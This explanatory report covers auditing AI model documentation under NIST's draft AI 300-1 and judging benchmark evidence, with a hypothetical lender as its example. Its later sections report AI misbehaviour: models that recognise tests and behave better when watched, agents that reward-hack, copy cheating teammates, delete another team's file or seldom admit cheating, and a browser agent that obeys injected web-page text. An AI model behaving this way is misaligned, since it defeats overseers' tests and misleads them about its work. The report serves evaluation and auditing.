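The date of such a warning can matter as much as its content. Suppose Tarnbrook starts marketing loans to new graduates in June, and the model recommends refusing many who would have repaid. If the March card contained the warning, managers cannot say that nobody knew. If it first appeared in a July revision, they might have a defence, though an internal test report from February showing the problem would undermine it. The auditor needs every version of the card, because the current one shows only what Tarnbrook eventually disclosed.

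### NIST's draft standard for model documents

NIST is trying to standardise this kind of document. In July 2026 it released a draft, AI 300-1, by Amironesei and Dunietz, and opened it for comment until 16 September. NIST plans to publish a final version and then offer it to the American committee that works on AI standards with ISO and the IEC. NIST will be one of many participants there, so the details could change considerably.

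The draft is voluntary, and its "shall" has no regulatory force. But a company can validly claim that a document conforms to the draft only if the document meets every requirement marked "shall". This gives an auditor a criterion that a company can clearly fail, which many parts of NIST's risk framework do not provide. How much a claim of conformity is worth depends on which provisions NIST has marked "shall" rather than "should".

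All the qualities that NIST wants in a document are recommendations. There are eight of them:

- *Correctness*: the contents are factual, technically precise and based on evidence.
- *Comprehensibility*: the intended readers can understand it.
- *Informativeness*: it has as much detail as those readers need.
- *Judiciousness*: it leaves out private, proprietary or irrelevant information.
- *Freshness*: a document presented as current matches the latest version of the model.
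- *Interoperability*: it follows common conventions, with a version that software can read.
- *Findability and availability*: readers can locate and open it easily.
- *Maintainability*: staff can update one part without rewriting the rest.

A company could therefore publish an outdated document, and perhaps an inaccurate one, and still claim conformity. No "shall" requirement obliges the company or the assessor to check a test score, though an assessor might argue that a false score is not "evidence regarding the model's quality" and so does not belong in the evaluation field.

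The requirements are in the templates. The model template has eight main fields. NIST also offers a stricter "default profile", which adds subfields and raises the status of several main fields.

| Field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
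| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

#### A conforming document with nothing about safety

Under the base template, the identifying field must contain enough information for a reader to determine whether a given model is the one described. Tarnbrook could meet the template with this:

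> **Identifying Descriptors**
>
> Tarnbrook Model, version 3.0, released by Tarnbrook on 2 March 2026.

An assessor who doubted Tarnbrook's labelling might also want a hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file does. The document would then identify the model very well, but a reader would still not know that the model is used to judge loan applicants, what data Tarnbrook trained it on, or whether anyone has tested it.

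Tarnbrook could then truthfully announce that its documentation conforms to NIST's base template. Any developer, careful or careless, could write the same document in a minute, so it provides almost no evidence that the model is safe (its likelihood ratio for that claim is about 1). The document does help an auditor match other evidence, such as a test report on version 3.0, to the right model.

Two of NIST's other rules make longer documents easier to audit. If a document contains information that matches a field, the field must be present and must contain that information or a reference to it. Each field must also exclude irrelevant information. A document that mentions a failed test only in a paragraph about licences therefore doesn't conform. An auditor who finds no evaluation field in a conforming document can conclude that the document contains no evaluation results, though the developer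 may have some elsewhere.

#### How much the stricter profile changes

The default profile adds two unconditional requirements, a short description of the model and a version number for the document itself. Tarnbrook's document would grow to this:

> **Identifying Descriptors**
>
> Tarnbrook Model, version 3.0, released by Tarnbrook on 2 March 2026.
>
> **Description:** A small model that takes numbers as input and produces one number.
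>
> **Documentation version:** 1.0

Other requirements apply only in certain circumstances. A developer that lets outsiders use the model under specific terms must include the licence, with any limits on use. A developer that has set a retirement date for the model must state that date. A developer that reports separate results for several tasks must state which task each result covers. Tarnbrook does not let outsiders use its model, has set no retirement date and reports no results, so none of these requirements applies.

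The default profile also has a subfield for analysing risks and impacts, but NIST only recommends filling it in, and only if someone has publicly traced harm to this model or a similar one. The companion profile for datasets requires a risk analysis in the same circumstances. It is unclear why the requirement should be weaker for models.

The stricter profile also helps because NIST says developers should fill in recommended fields under most circumstances. If Tarnbrook leaves out its evaluation, the bank can ask why, and Tarnbrook can no longer reasonably answer that it was optional. The profile also recommends describing how the company made sure the document is accurate. That description may include who reviewed the document and when, which would tell an auditor whom to interview, but NIST leaves this detail optional. A document can omit all of this and still conform.

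A customer can close the gap by writing a profile, as anyone may, that makes optional fields compulsory and specifies what goes in them. The bank could write one for consumer lending with a rule such as "Evaluation (required): of the borrowers who repaid, the share the model would have refused, measured on the previous calendar year's loans, with the number of loans tested." A certification scheme can also turn NIST's recommendations into requirements. The claim "Conforms to AI 300-1" is therefore incomplete unless the company names either the base template or a particular profile, as the draft requires, and the reader should look up what that profile requires.

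#### Why NIST made so much optional

NIST wants the templates to work for any organisation and any kind of AI model, from a small predictive model to a large language model. But a field that matters in one setting may be pointless in another. For example, Amironesei and Dunietz say a profile for medical data would probably require privacy policies, while one for astronomical images probably wouldn't. They therefore kept the base template as flexible as possible and put the stricter requirements in profiles, which an organisation can replace if they don't fit.

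More disclosure also has drawbacks. Details of training data can expose people's personal information or a company's trade secrets, and evaluation results can help attackers. Long documents are harder for the public to understand and for staff to keep current, and a small company may not have the people to write one. NIST says industry in particular told it that a common format would save time and effort. But NIST wants companies to adopt the standard voluntarily, and very few might use a template with 50 compulsory fields.

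These are good reasons for letting the contents vary, but they don't fully explain why a conforming document may omit a subject without comment. NIST could require every main field to be present and let the developer write "not tested" or "withheld to protect trade secrets". That would take a few lines, reveal no secrets, and suit companies of any size. It would also give an auditor a statement to check, where an unexplained omission could have several meanings.

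### The model is only part of the system

NIST's draft covers models and datasets but not whole AI systems. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, or weights, which leaves out components that developers often ship with a model, such as a filter that blocks harmful output. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that practices for documenting systems are less mature, and that NIST found no principled way to include some components and not others.

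At Tarnbrook, the cut-off and the underwriter's review both fall outside this definition. Suppose the company lowers the cut-off, and the share of borrowers who would have repaid but whom the model recommends refusing rises from 12% to 25%. The architecture and parameters haven't changed, so a card that covers only those is still accurate, even though about twice as many good borrowers now get a loan only if an underwriter overrules the model. A system card that included the cut-off would need a new version.

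The gap is wider for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Often one company builds the agent and another builds the model inside it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Only four of the agents had agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

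An auditor can learn little about what an agent will do from a card for its underlying model, however thorough. Staufer and colleagues point out that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. One of their case studies is Comet, a browser from Perplexity that can act on a user's behalf. In 2025 security researchers showed that Comet could treat text hidden in a malicious web page as a command. The damage such an attack can do depends on what the browser lets the model open, read and send. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself.

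An auditor can start by listing the parts of the system that affect the claim. For a claim about wrongful refusals at Tarnbrook, these are the model, the cut-off, the underwriter and the software that displays the score. The auditor then checks which of these parts the documents cover. A developer may call a document a "system card" even if most of the tests it reports used the model alone, so the title isn't a reliable guide to what the document covers.

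### Cards for versions no longer in use

Suppose Tarnbrook replaces version 3 with version 4 on 5 October 2026 and leaves the version 3 card on its website. Everything on the card is still true of version 3, but a bank that reads it in November may think it describes the model now used to assess applicants.

NIST's draft recommends that an organisation make documentation available for the most recent version of a model and show when it last updated any information gathered after release. The requirement to identify the model is more useful here, because the bank can ask Tarnbrook which version scored applications on a given day and compare the answer with the card. Comparing hashes would also expose a retrained model that still carried the old version number.

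How well the old card describes the new model depends on what changed. If Tarnbrook only added another year of loans to the training data, the warning about short credit histories probably still applies. If it switched to a different type of model, the warning may be obsolete and the new model may have new weaknesses. A change log would help the bank judge, but the default profile makes one optional. Judging is harder for customers who use a model over the internet, because they may not notice an update unless the supplier announces it.

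Conversely, a developer can revise the card without changing the model. The default profile's document version number helps an auditor tell the revisions apart. But NIST recommends only that organisations consider whether and how to keep old versions. The card a customer relied on in March might no longer exist in December, so the bank should save its own dated copy.

### How complete are the documents?

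Researchers usually measure completeness by listing what a developer could disclose and counting how much of it they can find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses how much data it used to build its main model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time.

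The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. On average, companies earned 27% of the points for disclosing how they built their models, including training data and computing power, and 49% of the points for disclosing how people use the models and what the companies do about misuse.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the drop is a poor measure of how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, made others stricter, kept only 9 unchanged and scored some companies for the first time. Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Scores also reflect how much effort a company puts into the exercise, since they rose by nearly 10 points on average after companies responded to the initial ones.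 A point generally means that a company has disclosed something, whether or not anyone has checked it.

For their index of AI agents, Staufer and colleagues collected 45 pieces of information on each of 30 products from public sources and invited the developers to correct them. They found no information for 17% of the 1,350 entries and for 56% of the 240 entries on safety. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results. The index describes the products at the end of 2025, and some developers will have published more since. It uses "none" only where the researchers confirmed that something did not exist, and "none found" where they found no information. An auditor's notes should make the same distinction.

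#### Model cards on Hugging Face

In December 2025, 753,881 of the about 2.3 million models on Hugging Face, or 33%, had no model card, according to Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*. Many of the models without cards may be experiments that nobody else was meant to use.

Where model cards exist, developers tend to write more about how a model works than about what could go wrong. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied about 32,000 cards and found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later review of 100 cards, found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model produces its outputs. The two studies may differ on evaluation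 because they used different cards, or because the later one counted a bare accuracy figure as coverage.

Popular models seem to have better model cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models and found that 12 had explicit material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, but six had none.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) illustrate how an overall score can mislead. They used an automatic tool to produce an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and documentation, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average inventory scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every inventory had all the required fields, but these cover basic details such as a serial number and the version of the file format. The model-card material, which includes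 limitations and ethical considerations, was on average 19.5% complete. A company could therefore truthfully report "100% of required fields complete" even if its inventory contained little of this more informative material.

The 19.5% figure may understate what developers wrote, because the tool can miss a limitation described in ordinary prose. An auditor with a few models to examine is better off reading the cards than relying on such a score.

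Bajcsy and Keyrouz also tested whether better-documented models are more widely used. They compared model cards with a September 2025 outline of NIST's draft and found that similarity to the outline correlated weakly with downloads in two mixed samples of models (0.31 and 0.33) and not at all among the most popular models. Even the weak correlation may be unreliable, because it depends on counting words that the cards share with NIST's templates. By the same counts, "benchmarks" and "available" appear in none of nearly 1.6 million cards, which is hard to believe. Popular models may also have better cards simply because larger teams built them.

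### Do staff behave differently when they expect publication?

Amironesei and Dunietz write that staff "often behave differently when they expect that their decisions will be made visible". They infer that outsiders will probably trust a model more if its developers expected to publish documentation, even if they never published it. If this is right, a model card is also evidence about how the developers worked, because expecting to write it may have made them more careful.

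The idea is plausible, because an engineer who must publish the results for people with short credit histories has a reason to look at them before release, and perhaps to fix the problem. But the draft offers no evidence for it, and its bibliography is still empty.

Other research provides only indirect support. The 12 practitioners who filled in a model card for PASTA, the compliance tool built by Yang and colleagues, said the work was demanding but valuable for reflecting on their system's design. Their comments are about the effect of writing a card rather than publishing one, and they don't show that the practitioners changed the system afterwards.

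Staff who expect a model card to be published may also change what they write more than what they do. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews with developers who were selective about which ethical issues they documented. An engineer at Tarnbrook who worries that a model performs badly for some age groups could improve the model, leave the result out of the card, or never run the test. Either of the last two would make the card a less reliable description of the model.

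A company with many models could test directly whether expecting to publish a model card changes how a team works. At the start of development, it could tell a randomly chosen half of its teams that it will publish their cards and tell the rest that theirs are for internal use, then compare how many tests the teams ran and how many problems they fixed before release. Without such an experiment, an auditor can look for signs in a single project. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest writing partial documents at milestones during development. If an early draft mentions a weakness that the final card omits, the auditor can check whether the team changed the model or only deleted the sentence.

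## What a benchmark report can show

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark report records what the model did on those tasks, so it can be much better evidence of performance than a policy or a statement of intended use. But companies often conclude more from a score than the test supports.

Suppose Tarnbrook adds a language model that reads applicants' payslips and enters their monthly income in the loan application. The bank requires the system to get the income right for at least 90% of applicants. The model's supplier reports a score of 90% on 200 payslips. To conclude from this that the system meets the bank's requirement, a reader has to accept seven premises:

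1. The test measures the property the bank cares about.
2. The model did not see the test items during training.
3. The testers gave the model a fair chance to show what it can do.
4. The model they tested is the one Tarnbrook will use.
5. The score is not a matter of luck.
6. The supplier did not pick this score from many.
7. The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

An auditor who is 95% sure of each premise should be only about 70% sure that all seven hold (0.95^7), if the doubts are independent. The payslip reader might still work well if one premise is false, but the score would no longer be good evidence that it does.

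### Whether the test measures the right property

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. They found weaknesses in the benchmarks' definitions, tasks and scoring that undermined the conclusions people drew from the results. Terms such as "reasoning" and "safety" have no agreed definition, so two tests with the same label may measure different things.

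The supplier's 200 payslips might all be clean digital files from large employers, while Tarnbrook's applicants mostly send phone photos. The scoring rule can also inflate the score. Some testers let a model try each item several times and count the item as correct if any attempt succeeds. A model that reads each payslip correctly 60% of the time would score about 94% with three attempts, but Tarnbrook would use only one.

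An average score may also not show how a model fails. One model might read 180 of 200 payslips correctly every time and always fail on the other 20, which are handwritten. Another might get any payslip wrong one time in ten. Both score 90%, but Tarnbrook could make the first model safe by sending handwritten payslips to a member of staff. That wouldn't work for the second, because its errors could occur on any payslip. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a gap between benchmark scores and reliability in use, found in more than 500 runs of 14 models.

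To check a benchmark's validity, an auditor needs a definition of the property being measured, the origin of the items, a sample of them, and the exact scoring rule. The report should also explain why the items resemble real use, as *Best Practice* (2026) advises. This guide for outside evaluators comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the EU. If another language model graded the answers, the Network recommends that testers compare its grades with human ones on a representative sample.

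### Test items in the training data

A model trained on the test questions may remember the answers. To measure how much this inflates scores, Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark of school arithmetic. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they report that some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, so training on the test questions doesn't always explain a high score on a public test.

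AI agents can also find the answers while taking the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination" and found examples on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. The agents used information they would not have had in the situation the test was meant to imitate. NIST's staff confirmed each case by hand, but their search tool may have missed others.

Keeping benchmark items private helps. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from their developers, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't inspect private items to judge whether they measure the right thing. An auditor can read them under a confidentiality agreement.

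A report should therefore give the date the testers wrote or published the items and the date the model's training data ends. It should also describe any search for overlap between the items and the training data, and state whether the model had internet access during the test. Tarnbrook can get new test items more easily than most companies, because last month's applicants sent it payslips that the supplier cannot have seen.

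### A fair chance to show ability

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test reveals what a model can do. With too little elicitation, a model scores below its real ability. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes stopped before solving a task in Irregular's cyberattack tests, so a low score there could mean that it lacked the skill or that it stopped too early.

Testers can also fit the prompt to the test, by rewriting it until the model does well on 200 payslips and then reporting the score on the same 200. The Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". As a starting point, it suggests experimenting on two to five items, using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and reporting the score only on the remaining 20% to 30%. With 200 payslips, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score, so chance affects it more than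 it would with all 200. A larger benchmark can hold back more items.

To check elicitation, the auditor needs the prompts, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the settings the testers tried and rejected, and a count of refusals. Reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model works on a problem before answering, matters a great deal. If the supplier tested at the highest setting and Tarnbrook pays for the lowest, the supplier's score is probably higher than Tarnbrook would get.

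### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Meta mentioned an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

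Testers sometimes have a good reason to test a different configuration from the one in public use. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the cyber safeguards to find out whether the models could break into a simulated company network. AISI states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use, so a reader needs another test to learn what the public can do with these models.

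The same model can also perform differently depending on who runs it. Some providers limit how much text it can take in, or store its weights at lower precision to save money. The Network advises evaluators to record the provider as well as the model version, and to investigate when results from a small trial differ greatly from published ones.

The auditor should compare the version number, system prompt, any filters and the provider in the report with those in Tarnbrook's software settings. To catch an unannounced update, Tarnbrook could rerun the same 100 payslips every month and look for a change in the results.

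### How much of a score is luck

Even a perfectly designed test contains only some of the payslips it could have contained. If the testers drew the items at random, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For a score of 90% on 200 items:

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

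margin = 1.96 × 2.1 = about 4 points

The model's true rate on payslips like these could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

| Items in the test | Margin around a score of 90% | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | 82% to 98% |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | 86% to 94% |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 88% to 92% |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | 89.4% to 90.6% |

A score of exactly 90% on 200 payslips cannot show that the model meets a requirement of at least 90%. For an auditor to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%, the model would have to read at least 188 of the 200 (94%) correctly.

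Many benchmark reports omit the margin of error. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. NIST's report AI 800-3 (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. A compliance claim is nearly always about the wider population. NIST offers statistical models for estimating the uncertainty and demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

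The simple formula gives too small a margin of error when items resemble each other. If the 200 payslips come from only ten employers, each with its own layout, the test contains much less information than 200 unrelated payslips would. Running each of the 200 items five times shows how consistent the model is, but it isn't equivalent to testing 1,000 items.

#### Rare failures at a large scale

A company usually wants to claim that serious failures almost never happen. Suppose the payslip reader could leak one applicant's data to another, and testers see no leak in 300 random trials. The true leak rate could still be about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, by the same rule of thumb that applies to clean samples of refusals.

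At Tarnbrook's 90,000 applications a year, a 1% rate would mean 900 leaks. For a widely used model that handles a million similar requests a day, it would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test result is consistent with either figure. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to 100 failures a day, and about three million to lower it to one a day.

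A report that claims a failure is rare should give the number of trials, how the testers chose them and the expected volume of use. If the trials were harder than ordinary use, for example because testers were attacking the system, the failure rate in ordinary use may be much lower, but an auditor can't calculate it from those trials.

### One score picked from many

The Llama 4 episode also involved selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before the release. LMArena let some developers do this and publish only the scores they chose.

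Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even if nobody cheats. Suppose the payslip supplier has ten versions of its model, each with a true rate of 90%, and tests each on a different random set of 200 payslips. The average score will be about 90%, but the best of the ten will typically score about 93% through luck. If the supplier reports only that score, a reader will think the model is better than it is. A fresh test of the winning version would probably give a score of about 90%.

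The bias shrinks when all ten versions are tested on the same items, because an easy set then raises all their scores. But the supplier can also choose among benchmarks, scoring rules or dates. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers report an inconsistent set of evaluations, which makes such choices hard to spot.

An auditor can't easily tell from a finished report how many runs came before it. The auditor needs logs of every run, labelled as a trial, a tuning run or a final test, and can check the number of runs against the supplier's computing bill. Preregistration helps more, because if the supplier recorded the benchmark, model version and scoring rule before the test, and a third party holds a dated copy, the supplier has much less room to choose them afterwards.

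### Models that recognise a test

A test can predict behaviour in deployment only if the model behaves similarly in both. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models had to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

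Recognising a test matters only if the model then acts differently. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reported that misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests when it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. This suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Both results are for models more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at spotting tests.

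Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. The Network advises evaluators to report how often this happens, and warns that a model may recognize a test without saying so. An auditor can't fully determine from a report whether the model recognized the test. The most useful evidence a report can include is the share of transcripts with such remarks, a comparison between obvious and realistic versions of the test, and results from real use.

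A model may also behave differently because its surroundings have changed, whether or not it recognises the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A report on agents tested alone is therefore weak evidence about a product in which agents share their work.

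This is one reason to keep measuring after release. NIST (2026) argues in AI 800-4 that organisations need such monitoring to confirm that a system works as expected in real settings and to catch changes over time. At Tarnbrook, a staff member could check 50 randomly chosen payslips each week against the income the model entered.

### Agents that cheat

An agent "reward hacks" when it satisfies a task's automatic checks without doing the task properly. Reward hacking can inflate the capability scores in a benchmark report, and it is also a safety failure that testers may want to measure for its own sake.

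On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. On its cheating benchmark, where lower scores are better, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 20 models at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

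Gray Swan defines Astra's figure as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios, so an agent could cheat in several scenarios and still score below 4% if it did so in only a few runs of each. Faisal describes the figure as a share of scenarios, but by that measure an agent that cheated in just one scenario would score 4%.

The sampling error is large. For Claude Opus 5.5, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about the width expected from 140 independent runs. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance, but the figures probably can't show whether Opus 5.5 cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon.

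Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which protects against contamination. It also runs the tests itself, so it is harder for a developer to choose its best result. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself but sells private ones to AI developers. A customer's main uncertainty is whether the 25 scenarios resemble its own work. Even if they did, an agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million tasks.

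A low cheating score also doesn't show that a model is safe in general. In the same tracker, Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

#### Cheating in capability tests

AISI found cheating in its own cyber tests by all five models it examined, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The testers had not prompted the models to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models less than half the time admitted they had done wrong. AISI used a language model to search the records for rule-breaking, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases.

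Human reviewers sometimes miss when a model takes a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks of Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, so that a program can record whenever a model takes one. The method reliably detects the use of planted shortcuts, but it can miss others that a model discovers.

An auditor reading a capability score should ask how the testers looked for cheating, how many cases they found, and whether they counted those runs as successes, failures or neither. How they counted them matters greatly when a benchmark serves as a proxy for autonomy, as TerminalBench did for GPT-5.3-Codex, because an agent that fools the scorer over many steps has arguably shown some of that autonomy.

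### Capability scores and safety scores

Companies cite both capability scores and safety scores as evidence of compliance, but the two support different claims. A capability score shows what a model can do under given conditions, while a safety score shows how often it does something harmful or how well its safeguards hold.

A model that solves a task without cheating or remembering the answer can do that task, but a model that fails might still succeed with better prompts or more attempts. High capability scores are therefore stronger evidence than low ones. In safety tests, bad results are the stronger evidence, because one harmful answer proves that the model can give it, while a model that gives none during testing may still do so in rare cases.

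The auditor should also consider which result the company wants. A supplier selling a payslip reader wants a high score, so the auditor should look hardest at contamination and selection. A developer that must add costly safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level wants a low score on the test for that level, so the auditor should concentrate on elicitation, including whether the testers used the best available tools and gave the model enough time. If the testers made little effort, the result could be reassuring even though the report contains no false statements.

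| Compliance claim | Test that fits | Result that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "The system reads at least 90% of payslips correctly" | Accuracy on recent payslips from real applicants | A high score on public items |
| "The model is below our threshold for cyberattacks" | A capability test with safeguards off and strong elicitation | A low score caused by refusals |
| "The public cannot easily use the model for cyberattacks" | Repeated attacks on the released system with safeguards on | A low score on a test of knowledge |
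| "Our agents follow the rules" | Realistic tasks with chances to cheat, and monitoring in use | A high score for completing tasks |

An attack success rate depends on how many attempts it covers. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons, attackers had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's defences in one attempt. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^50). Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban a user long before the fiftieth, but the 1.4% figure still supports only a claim about single attempts.

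A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show how much a model would help someone cause harm. Researchers measure that with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources such as a search engine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on such studies, which opened for comment in November 2026. "SI" is the new federal term for AI. A developer whose safety framework defines its threshold by how much a model helps a novice would need this kind of evidence to show directly that its model is below the threshold.

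### What the reporting formats ask for

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would standardise how people report evaluations. Despite their similar names, they document different things.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of one model's results. The summary lists the languages and input types the developer tested, then gives the benchmark, metric, prompting method and score for each ability. A separate part covers outside risk assessments. In the paper's example for OLMo 2, an open language model, that part contains only "N.A", so a reader can see that none was found. The template has no field for contamination or margins of error.

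*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) documents the test itself with 27 questions about who made it, what it measures, where its data came from, how it works and how reliable it is. The reliability questions cover contamination, threats to validity and sources of variation. A completed factsheet would help Tarnbrook's auditor judge whether a payslip benchmark was any good, but it wouldn't include the supplier's prompts or identify the version the supplier tested.

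Evaluation Cards combine information about the benchmark, the run and the model, and draw much of it automatically from existing databases. A reader would see which benchmark, which part of it and which metric produced a figure such as "90% on payslips". The cards also flag missing settings and differences between the results that organisations reported for the same measure. Because the tool works from published information, Reuel and colleagues leave it to other records, such as preregistrations, to document decisions made before or during a run.

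NIST's guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2, is a draft released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reports that it recommends error estimates, qualified claims and precautions against cheating. The Network's guidance builds on the draft and goes into more detail about elicitation, but leaves out the interpretation of results. Both are voluntary and tell evaluators how to work, so an auditor can draw criteria from them but can't expect a completed form.

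| Premise | EvalCards | Eval Factsheets | Evaluation Cards | The Network's guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test measures the right property | Names the ability and benchmark | Yes | Partly, from benchmark records | Yes |
| Items were not in the training data | No field | Yes, for the benchmark in general | Partly | Yes |
| Model had a fair chance | Prompting method | Little | Flags missing settings | Yes, in detail |
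| Tested model is the deployed one | Names the tested model | No | Matches different names for one model | Version and provider |
| Score is not luck | No field | Partly | Partly, by comparing reporters | Yes |
| Score was not picked from many | No | No | Leaves this to preregistration | Logs of all runs, preregistration |
| Model behaves the same untested | No | Little | Little | Reports of visible recognition |

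None of the formats can prove on its own that the deployed model is the one that was tested, because that requires records from the company using the model. Selective reporting is almost as hard to detect, because the supplier fills in the form after choosing which result to report.

Current practice falls well short of all these proposals. Reuel and colleagues applied their tool to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders had reported the same result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. Some of the missing details may be in documents the tool did not read.

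For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts or settings can produce such gaps even when nobody has made a mistake, so a score reported without its settings is hard to rely on.

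Some developers will need better records for legal reasons. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models to be internally and externally valid, and reproducible. A developer that relies on the code but has kept only its headline scores would struggle to demonstrate any of these.

### When a benchmark is strong evidence

A benchmark is most convincing when the claim is almost the same as the test. For example, Tarnbrook's 15% limit on wrongful refusals applies to the previous year's loans, and the data team measured a rate of 12% on 40,000 of those. Even if only 30,000 of those borrowers repaid, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point. A conventional statistical model cannot behave better in a test, because it always returns the same estimate for the same inputs. An auditor who obtained the loan records directly and got the same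 result with the deployed version would have very strong evidence that the model met this criterion.

The evidence is weaker for this year's applicants, who may differ from the borrowers of 2024. To support a claim about them, the data team could compare the two groups' incomes and credit histories, and later check which new borrowers repaid their loans. A claim that the model is fair or safe would need other tests.

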